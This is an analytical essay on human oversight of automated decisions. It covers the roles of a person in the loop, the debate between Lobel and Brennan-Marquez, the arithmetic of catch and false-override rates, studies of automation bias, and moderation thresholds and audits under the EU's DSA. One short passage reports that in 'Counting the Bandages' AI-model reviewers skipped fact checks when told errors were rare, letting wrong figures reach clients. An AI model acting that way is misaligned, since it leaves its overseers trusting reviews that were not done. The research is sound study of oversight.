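Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might fill, and one person often fills several. They count a supervisor who can step in as "in the loop", so the last column of this table separates positions that they group together. The first three rows cover the corrective role.

| Role | What the person needs | Positions that allow it |
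|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Evidence besides the machine's answer, time to look at it, power to change the result | In; on, if mistakes show before they do harm; over, for repeated mistakes |
| Correct for the situation | Facts that the machine lacks, freedom to depart from the general rule | In |
| Correct bias | Results for many people, compared by group | Over; in or on, once someone has identified the bias |
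| Resilience: take over or shut down when the system fails | Warning, practice, a safe way to stop | On; over, if the failure is slow |
| Justify the decision | Insight into how the machine reached it | In, including on appeal; over, for the rules themselves |
| Protect dignity | Attention to the individual, usually a chance to hear them | In, including on appeal |
| Be accountable | Power, information, judgment and time | Any, for whatever the person controls |
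| Stand in, as proof that someone has done something | To be visible | Any |
| Friction: slow the system down | A system that waits | In |
| "Warm body": keep a job | A job | In or on; over employs few people |
| Interface between system and user | An understanding of both | Any, or outside the loop altogether |

Michigan's unemployment agency shows why people want a person to correct errors. The agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud, send questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong when no person was involved, and 44 percent when a person reviewed them. The error rate was still high with review, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but the agency was clearly worse off without a reviewer.

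Correcting for the situation is different because the machine may be right in general. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may reasonably assume that the patient will accept a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one should adjust the estimate.

Bias is hard for a person in the loop to see. Some facial recognition software has made more mistakes on Black women than on White men. An officer who checks one match at a time cannot discover this, but an auditor with thousands of results can find the pattern and tell the officer about it. The officer can then take more care over the matches most likely to be wrong.

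A person who justifies a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that understanding, the person can only make up an explanation afterwards. The dignitary role rests on some people's belief that a machine's judgment reduces a person to data, and that a human decision shows respect in itself. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the overseer protects dignity by doing something, such as listening to an objection or taking account of unusual circumstances.

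Holding the person accountable is fair when they had real power to decide otherwise. Without that power, they may be there only to take the blame for others, as a "moral crumple zone".

The stand-in can be hard to distinguish from a real reviewer. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) study systems that appear to involve human judgment but don't, and supposedly automated systems with people working "behind the curtain". Crootof and colleagues borrow their example of a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only tell customers what the computer will allow. The clerk may still be a useful interface because they understand the forms, but a customer who thinks the clerk makes the decisions will waste time arguing.

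A person on the loop can fill most of these roles, but cannot correct for the situation, justify individual decisions, protect dignity or add friction. The system no longer waits for the person, so there is no friction, and someone watching a stream of decisions can give little attention to anyone affected by them. A platform or an army that sees the position as a compromise between having a person approve every decision and having them approve none may overlook these losses.

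### When the roles conflict

Whether a person's slowness is a fault depends on their role. A regulator worried about high-speed trading could require a person to sign off on every trade in order to slow trading down. The same delay would be disastrous in a system that shoots down missiles. Crootof and colleagues note that protecting the target's dignity is not a concern there either, since the target is a missile.

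Dignity can conflict with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues doubt that sentencing software will predict reoffending better than a judge, but think there might be reason to keep the judge even if it did. Keeping the judge would then mean that some defendants spend longer in prison, or that some victims suffer crimes that better predictions could have prevented. Fitting a sentence to the individual also conflicts with treating similar defendants alike, one of the attractions of using software.

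People also disguise one role as another. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) describes a 2023 California bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Supporters promoted it as a way to improve safety and to protect the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill the next year. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, approves of the vetoes and wants lawmakers to treat safety and jobs as separate questions. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about warm bodies in general. Requiring better software might do more to make trucks safer, and if a law is meant to save jobs, the public should be able to debate what those jobs cost.

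### Railways, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues take their examples of good regulation from three American agencies that design rules around the limits of human operators.

The railway regulator has the most specific rules. For systems that can stop a train automatically, they cover the operator's attention, memory and expectations. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, so that she doesn't lose track of what the train is doing, and must tell her what the automation has done and why. Displays can use no more than seven colours and must show urgent information in the centre of her view. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what operators do.

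After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator began requiring some applicants to submit a control room design that reflected the latest research on human operators. The details are in separate documents, including 563 pages of guidelines on topics such as alarms and workstations. The FDA requires makers of some medical devices to test whether the intended users can operate them, but its guidance is much more general. The agency asks for an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use", presumably because a device may be used in a dark room, a noisy ward or a moving ambulance.

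All three agencies also consider the operator's screen, training and employer. A person may have the formal power to overrule software but a strong reason not to. Many American states make doctors consult software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

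Crootof and colleagues call these regimes successful, though they describe what the rules require rather than how many accidents the rules prevented. They admit that such rules are expensive, and that all three regimes come from fields where failure can kill and everyone agrees on the aim. It is much harder to test whether a reviewer has protected someone's dignity. They doubt, for instance, that a person who checks facial recognition matches would do anything about the power that the technology gives the police. They conclude that audits, performance standards or a right to contest the decision will sometimes work better than a person in the loop.

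### Lobel's case for leaving people out

Lobel is puzzled that lawmakers are most eager to require human involvement when the stakes are highest, even in fields where machines do better. She proposes "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI and a duty to use it wherever it outperforms people. Under her proposal, the law would in some cases forbid a person to intervene.

Lobel's main argument is that lawmakers should compare people and machines fairly on current performance, how many people each can serve, how well others can understand their decisions and trace their failures, their prospects for improvement, and the liability rules that apply to them. She thinks the debate usually gives too much attention to machines' failures and too little to people's. People tend to prefer what they already have, distrust anything artificial and overestimate their own skill, so they hold machines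 to a higher standard.

One of her best examples involves no advanced technology. American laws allow many people with convictions to clear their records, but they have to apply. Colleen Chien, another law professor, argues that the state should use software to clear the records without an application. A clerk who had to approve each case might add little except delay, and the people waiting would miss out on jobs and the chance to vote.

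Lobel also points to aviation, where international rules let aircraft fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule. The pilots are on the loop, because they can still disconnect the autopilot, but the rule shows that regulators will take a routine task away from skilled people when a machine does it more precisely.

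Some of her evidence is weaker. She cites an official figure that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious road crashes. This is only half of the comparison she asks for, because it leaves out the crashes that software would cause on the same roads. She also cites Amit Haim's finding that software improved the work of child abuse investigators and made invasive investigations less likely. Because that software assisted the investigators, the finding is a reason to give people better tools rather than to remove them.

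Lobel argues that requiring a human to make the final decision also feeds irrational fears of AI, and mentions experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. Those patients may have misjudged the risk. They may also have wanted something besides accuracy, such as a doctor who would answer their questions, in which case their choice was not obviously irrational.

### Judgment by someone who could be judged

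In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on grounds that would hold even if machines were perfectly accurate. They accept that people can catch some errors that machines miss, but expect this reason for keeping people involved to "wear thin" as the technology improves.

Their reason is democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make a decision should be liable to face the same kind of decision themselves, an idea they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a stranger of theft knows that another jury could one day try her. Software does not face trial, so they would accept robot jurors only when there are robot defendants. They concede that juries did not arise for this reason, but count it among the best reasons for keeping them.

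In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that being able to trade places with the accused makes it easier to show mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Software could reduce a sentence for remorse, but they would presumably see that as applying another rule rather than showing mercy.

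Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve them in another way. Suppose one such end is to stop judges from favouring their own class. Human judges need to be subject to the law they apply because they have interests to protect. A machine with no such interests might not need the same restraint, though its designers would. This is a good reply if role-reversibility is only a means, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks defendants are owed judgment by an equal.

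The argument is about public power in a democracy, and it does not apply easily to the three recurring examples. A radiologist may need a mammogram herself, but she advises her patient and does not rule over her, so the argument gives little reason to keep her. It applies better to a moderator who also uses the platform. The officer who approves a strike is the hardest case. Soldiers have traditionally risked the same fate as their enemies, but an officer at a distant base may face little risk, and the people in the building being targeted are not fellow citizens who share in making the rules.

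### What each side would count as success

Suppose a state uses software to help decide which prisoners to release on parole. The software alone gets 5 of every 100 decisions wrong. A judge who sees its recommendation and can overrule it gets 8 wrong.

By Lobel's standard, the judge has failed, and a prisoner should be able to demand the software's decision without her. Lobel would count fewer mistakes as success, with or without a person, provided the machine also did well on the other comparisons. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept the figures and still keep the judge, because what matters to them is who judges whom. They would have more reason to worry if she approved every recommendation without thinking about the prisoner, since the judgment would then be hers in name only.

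Crootof and colleagues would first ask what the legislature wanted her to do. If it wanted her to correct errors, it should redesign or abolish her job, because she is adding errors. If it wanted someone to hear each prisoner and explain the decision, it should check whether she does that, and admit that it is accepting three more wrong decisions in every hundred in return.

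## How often a person catches the machine's mistakes

A reviewer can catch many of a machine's mistakes and still make the results worse by changing decisions that were right. The parole judge who turned five wrong decisions in a hundred into eight might have corrected two of the software's five mistakes but also changed five of its 95 right decisions. That would leave three old mistakes and five new ones.

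### The arithmetic of review

Call the machine's error rate *e*. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the mistakes the reviewer missed, and the second counts the correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changed. Review reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)f, which is the same as e being greater than f/(d + f).

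The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer would change the results of 10,000 decisions by machines of different quality. The reviewer catches half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly changes only 2 percent of its correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Mistakes before review | Caught | Added | Mistakes after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 | 6.8% |
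| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 | about 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 | about 2% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better machine leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more right decisions that the reviewer could wrongly change. This reviewer fixes as many mistakes as they introduce when the machine errs 3.8 percent of the time. If the machine errs 1 percent of the time, the reviewer must wrongly change fewer than about one right decision in 200 to fix more mistakes than they introduce. At 0.1 percent, the limit is about one in 2,000.

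This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. When some do more harm than others, the number of mistakes caught and the number added should each be multiplied by the average harm of those mistakes. At a 1 percent error rate, the reviewer adds about four mistakes for each one caught, so review is worthwhile if a caught mistake would have done more than four times the harm of an added one. A radiologist who finds tumours that the software missed, but also causes some needless second appointments, may easily pass that test. A moderator who restores wrongly removed jokes, but also a few real threats, may fail it even if the machine errs often.

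### Two measured examples

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, and showed them an AI model's answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was wrong about exactly a quarter of them. Participants overrode 39 percent of the AI's wrong answers but also 28 percent of its right ones. Their final answers were wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the AI alone.

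Those participants had some experience buying cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers. Experts did better in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10 percent of the correct ratings. Even at those rates, if every disagreement changed the result, review would help only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5 percent of the time.

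But the experts did not always act on their disagreement. They revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases with a planted error and 17 percent of cases without one. An employer who asks reviewers only whether they noticed a problem will therefore overestimate how often they catch mistakes.

Reviewers who catch more of the machine's mistakes also tend to overturn more of its correct decisions. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, separates a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell right decisions from wrong ones, from their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they object. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious lowers the criterion, so both rates rise. Greater sensitivity lets reviewers catch more mistakes without overturning more correct decisions.

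### Why people miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may overlook signs of an error or believe that the machine's judgment is better than their own. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is held accountable for the result.

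How often people catch the machine's mistakes also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Americans checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure for every error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. An employer who demands a written reason only from reviewers who disagree with the machine creates the same incentive to agree. In the study, paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

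People who miss a mistake often feel sure that they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills gave six small tasks to an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these faults. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

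*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a well-documented finding that people watching for a rare signal are less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. The programmers may have relaxed within minutes. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across the whole session, programmers who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't, so such a warning may help only briefly.

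It can be reasonable for a reviewer to relax when the machine is nearly always right, because most of the time spent checking is wasted. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better AI gives the person overseeing it more reason to stop paying attention, so a firm may get the best joint performance from a worse AI. The catch rate in the formula may therefore fall as the machine's errors become rare, and the false override rate may fall too. A reviewer who approves everything adds no mistakes but also catches none, even though the employer is paying for the check.

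*Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates the harm that misplaced trust can do. Its reviewers were AI models, so the test illustrates the incentives but is not evidence about human attention. They checked drafts, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When the experimenters told them that the error rate was only 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of trouble later, at 600 minutes for each wrong figure that reached the client.

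A person who notices a problem may still lack situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing and what is happening around it. Tesla's drivers had less than a second to regain that awareness. Psychologists describe someone in this state as "out of the loop" even if they have full power to intervene. The table of positions uses the term in a different sense.

People who oversee a machine gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while taking away the practice that made them good at it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adds that people who trust an AI to spot hazards are poorly placed to notice the ones it leaves out.

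The seven programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults, while the six beginners fixed 17 percent. Programmers who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. If Bainbridge is right, a trial with today's experts, who learned the job without the machine, may overestimate how well their successors will review its work.

Pride is one cause of false overrides. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who had more reason to worry about how they looked to others followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was 85 percent accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25 percent of the time.

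### Does the person improve on the machine?

Many experiments ask whether AI helps people. Oversight raises the opposite question, and answering it requires a measurement of how the machine does alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Combinations performed better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

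Much of the result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse by 0.54.

In two tasks from the same research, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people saw its answers in the same way. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a human reviewer adds most where the machine is weak, which is also where an organisation has least reason to use the machine.

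Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the fewer comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers themselves checked only small samples. Still, the pattern has now appeared in two sets of papers that hardly overlap.

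Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts the result in a particular case. In more than 95 percent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these findings are weak evidence about people on the loop, who watch a system and can interrupt it.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people a single session, no practice and no information about whether their answers had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.3, though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations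 but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

### Overseeing a biased recommender

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models that graded these people as job or loan applicants. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

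Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, and others saw grades from one of the two kinds of AI. The researchers told this second group whether relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. They favoured women when working without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias over nationality.

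The professionals often ignored the AI, so automation bias does not explain this well. Even when its advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. They rejected a lot of advice but were not especially suspicious of the biased AI. In the formula, a reviewer who overrides right and wrong decisions equally often has a catch rate equal to the false override rate, and reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

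The professionals had a financial reason to tolerate bias, because they were paid more when the applicant they chose did well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. This incentive may make the experiment more realistic, since real recruiters also answer to an employer. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

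In a smaller hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people followed biased recommendations more readily. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with AI advice that ranged from neutral to severely biased by race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices tended to reflect the bias in the advice. A person's presence did not remove the discrimination in either experiment, though the results point to different reasons.

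### What improves review

The most popular remedy is to have the machine explain its answers. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of the machine's right answers that people accepted from 70 to 75 percent, but did not help people catch its wrong ones. People's overall accuracy still rose, because agreeing more often with a machine that is usually right raises accuracy. Even the most accurate group, at 67 percent, would have done better by always agreeing with the machine.

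Showing people more of how the AI reached its answer could even make them worse at catching its mistakes. Some participants saw separate AI verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two verdicts matched, participants who saw them caught only 25 percent of the AI's mistakes, while those who didn't caught 37.5 percent. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that showing people an AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

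Explanations seem to help when they make an answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. That may be why citations worked well in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The reviewers checked whether court documents met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond to the lawsuit. An AI assistant that cited the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. A reviewer can open a cited page and see whether the date of the last payment is there, which is easier than checking a confident paragraph about a car's value.

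Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept the machine's answer, for instance by having them give their own first. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but three versions of it failed in a trial on psychiatric risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the versions that best reduced over-reliance in earlier research often frustrated people most, so an employer can expect reviewers to look for ways around them. A delay alone may do little, since participants in the used-car experiment had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds and still missed most of the AI's mistakes.

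Showing the machine's answer only after a person has given their own preserves the person's independent view, even when that view is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent, whether or not the AI was right. This helps if confident people are usually correct, but the programmers were often confident and wrong, and reviewers like them would reject good advice as readily as bad advice.

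Feedback may help people catch more mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. The programmers saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28 to 51 percent, although practice may account for part of this. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Many real jobs also provide little feedback, especially where the people harmed by a mistake cannot report it.

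Employers can plant known errors to give reviewers feedback and measure how many they catch. Including correct cases also shows how often reviewers wrongly override the machine. The results depend heavily on which errors are planted. In *EduPanel*, experts spotted 29 percent of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55 percent of those wrong by four. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how many real errors people catch. Once a system's obvious mistakes have been fixed, most of those it still makes will be subtle.

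Dividing the work between a person and a machine may be better than having the person check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this was an exploratory comparison between studies. This fits the formula because, if someone can identify the kinds of case where the machine often fails, a reviewer who sees only those has more mistakes to catch and fewer correct decisions to spoil.

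### Rules that assume the reviewer can do the job

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021). Some restrict decisions made by software alone, others stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that governments have been relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, because people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

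A further part of the argument is that requiring human oversight can leave the public worse off than having none. The policy is meant to restrain flawed or controversial tools, but it helps to legitimise them, because an agency can adopt one more easily if it can point to a human reviewer. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites research that similarly implies that putting a person in the loop leads to more use of AI but may reduce accuracy.

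Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Others draw a narrower conclusion from similar evidence. Walter (2023) recommends using human monitors only where tests have shown that they prevent harm in that specific case. The Parliament Magazine's article calls for a law requiring such tests. It also notes that oversight sometimes works, as when British child welfare experts corrected bad algorithmic advice and drivers took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations.

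On this view, the person and the machine should be tested together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the optimistic case that if a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 40 percent, both will miss the same hazard only 8 percent of the time, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. Automation bias undermines that condition, because a reviewer who has seen the machine's answer tends to repeat its mistakes. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which add up when either the person or the AI can raise one. Only a joint test can measure both effects.

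Green and the advocates of testing agree that agencies need evidence before they rely on a reviewer, but they may disagree about what to do when a reviewer fails. Someone interested only in accuracy might remove the reviewer and keep the machine. Green would presumably count the failure against the machine too, since the agency had offered the reviewer as a reason to trust it. Green would also require more than a passed test, because the public might reject an accurate system for other reasons.

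Testing reviewers also becomes harder as machines improve. If a system errs once in a thousand decisions, its owner needs about 50,000 decisions to observe 50 mistakes. Planting extra errors would speed up the test, but the reviewers would probably be more alert than in the real job because mistakes would no longer be rare.

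## Content moderation: people set the rules and see a small share of decisions

The eight largest social networks in the European Union recorded about 630 million restrictions on posts, accounts and advertisements in the second half of 2025, or roughly 3.4 million a day. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) bases this count on a public database that EU law requires platforms to fill in. At that volume, platforms use people mainly to write the rules, judge doubtful cases and hear complaints.

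### One photograph's path

When a user uploads the photograph of a wounded civilian, the platform's software first turns it into a hash, a string of characters that identifies the file, and checks it against a database of hashes of forbidden files. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a ruling by an American federal appeals court, describes how Google does this for child sexual abuse material. An expert reviewer looks at a file, confirms what it shows and adds its hash to the database. Software can then recognise every identical copy without anyone looking again.

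Any change to a photograph changes this kind of hash, so platforms also use looser methods. Google's video tool flags slightly altered copies and videos in which only one part matches, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

The photograph of the civilian is new, so it matches no known image, and a classifier scores it for gore. It scores 93 percent, above the policy team's removal threshold of 90, so the system removes it. Suppose the team has also set a lower threshold of 60. The system then sends anything between 60 and 90 to a moderator and leaves anything lower alone unless somebody reports it.

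At 75 percent, a moderator would have been in the loop for the removal, but the photograph would have stayed online until she reviewed it. The platform could instead hide queued posts until she approves them. She would do the same work, but a backlog would keep harmless posts hidden instead of leaving harmful ones online. A platform may also have a duty team on the loop, which watches removals as they happen and can restore posts or switch off a malfunctioning classifier, while the policy team stays over the loop.

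In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles a user whose post is restricted to a statement of reasons. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises it, the notice must state the restriction, the facts behind it, which rule the post broke and why, whether the platform used automated means, and how to seek redress.

The user can then complain to the platform under Article 20. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. The DSA has no such rule for the original removal, so software can remove content on its own, and a person has to be involved only if the user complains. It is unclear whether "supervision" means that a moderator decides each complaint or watches software decide them.

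If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to an independent dispute settlement body. Its staff look at the photograph afresh, but the platform does not have to follow their decision.

### How a threshold sets the workload

Thresholds also determine how many moderators a platform needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million posts a day score between 60 and 90 percent and a moderator spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing them would take about 8,300 hours, or some 1,040 eight-hour shifts without breaks, every day. If the policy team widened the range, moderators would have more posts to review and the platform would need more shifts.

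| Scores that go to a moderator | Posts a day | Hours | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 percent | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 1,042 |
| 60 to 95 percent | 1,200,000 | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| 50 to 90 percent | 2,500,000 | 20,833 | 2,604 |

Raising the upper threshold to 95 percent would send our photograph to a moderator. Lowering the lower threshold to 50 percent would catch more forbidden posts that the classifier is unsure about, but it would add far more work because harmless posts greatly outnumber harmful ones. If the policy team lowers it and the platform hires no more moderators, each moderator has 12 seconds per post instead of 30, which can make the job impossible even if the instructions stay the same.

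Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok's AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance*, an article on a marketing site, reports that moderators in TikTok's Berlin office reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, the only real figure available for that office. At that rate, a moderator working eight hours without a break has 29 seconds per video. That may be enough to recognise pornography, but it is very little time to decide whether footage of a wounded person is news or a celebration of the attack, especially if the answer depends on the caption, the speaker's dialect and who posted it.

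A very large platform could afford to have people check more decisions than they do now. TikTok reported about 259 million actions under its own rules in the EU in the second half of 2025, or 1.4 million a day. At 30 seconds each, checking all of them would take nearly 1,500 eight-hour shifts a day, which would be expensive but within such a company's means. It would cost far more to check every video that users upload, or to give each removal the several minutes that a hard case deserves.

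### What an audit can find

People over the loop can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* decisions includes at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, an auditor has to check a random sample of about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At 30 seconds per decision, that takes 25 hours, or roughly three shifts.

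Three shifts are far less work than a thousand, but the calculation holds only if the auditor recognises the fault whenever it appears. An auditor who notices it half the time must review about 6,000 decisions. A sample of 3,000 contains three examples on average, and these may look like unrelated slips. On a platform that makes a million decisions a day, the same fault affects 1,000 users daily.

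Faults that affect only a small group are easier to miss. Suppose one language accounts for 1 percent of all decisions, and the classifier gets one in 1,000 of those wrong because it confuses war reporting with gore. An auditor who samples the whole platform needs about 300,000 decisions to have the same chance of seeing an example as one who samples 3,000 in that language alone. But before anyone samples the language alone, someone has to suspect a problem with it or decide to audit every language separately.

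Finding forbidden posts that the system left up is harder still, and a platform that reports only overall accuracy can hide how many its system misses. If 1,000 posts in a million break a rule, a system that removes nothing is 99.9 percent accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) therefore argues that the DSA's requirement to report accuracy should mean reporting precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system flags.

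An auditor can estimate precision by checking a sample of removals. To estimate recall, she also has to search the posts that stayed up, and in this example she would read about a thousand to find one violation. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling instead. The auditor uses a classifier to group posts by how likely they are to break the rule, checks more posts from the groups with higher likelihood, and weights the results to represent the whole platform. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the number of posts people had to read.

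### What the platforms report

The harmonised reports that platforms now file under the DSA include both measures. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the figures that the platforms calculated for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Actions it took on its own initiative under its terms, EU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 172 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 56 million | 97% | 73% |
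| Pinterest | 184 million | 96% | 93% |
| TikTok | 259 million | 98% | 94% |
| X | 21 million | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 30 million | 86% | 0.15% |

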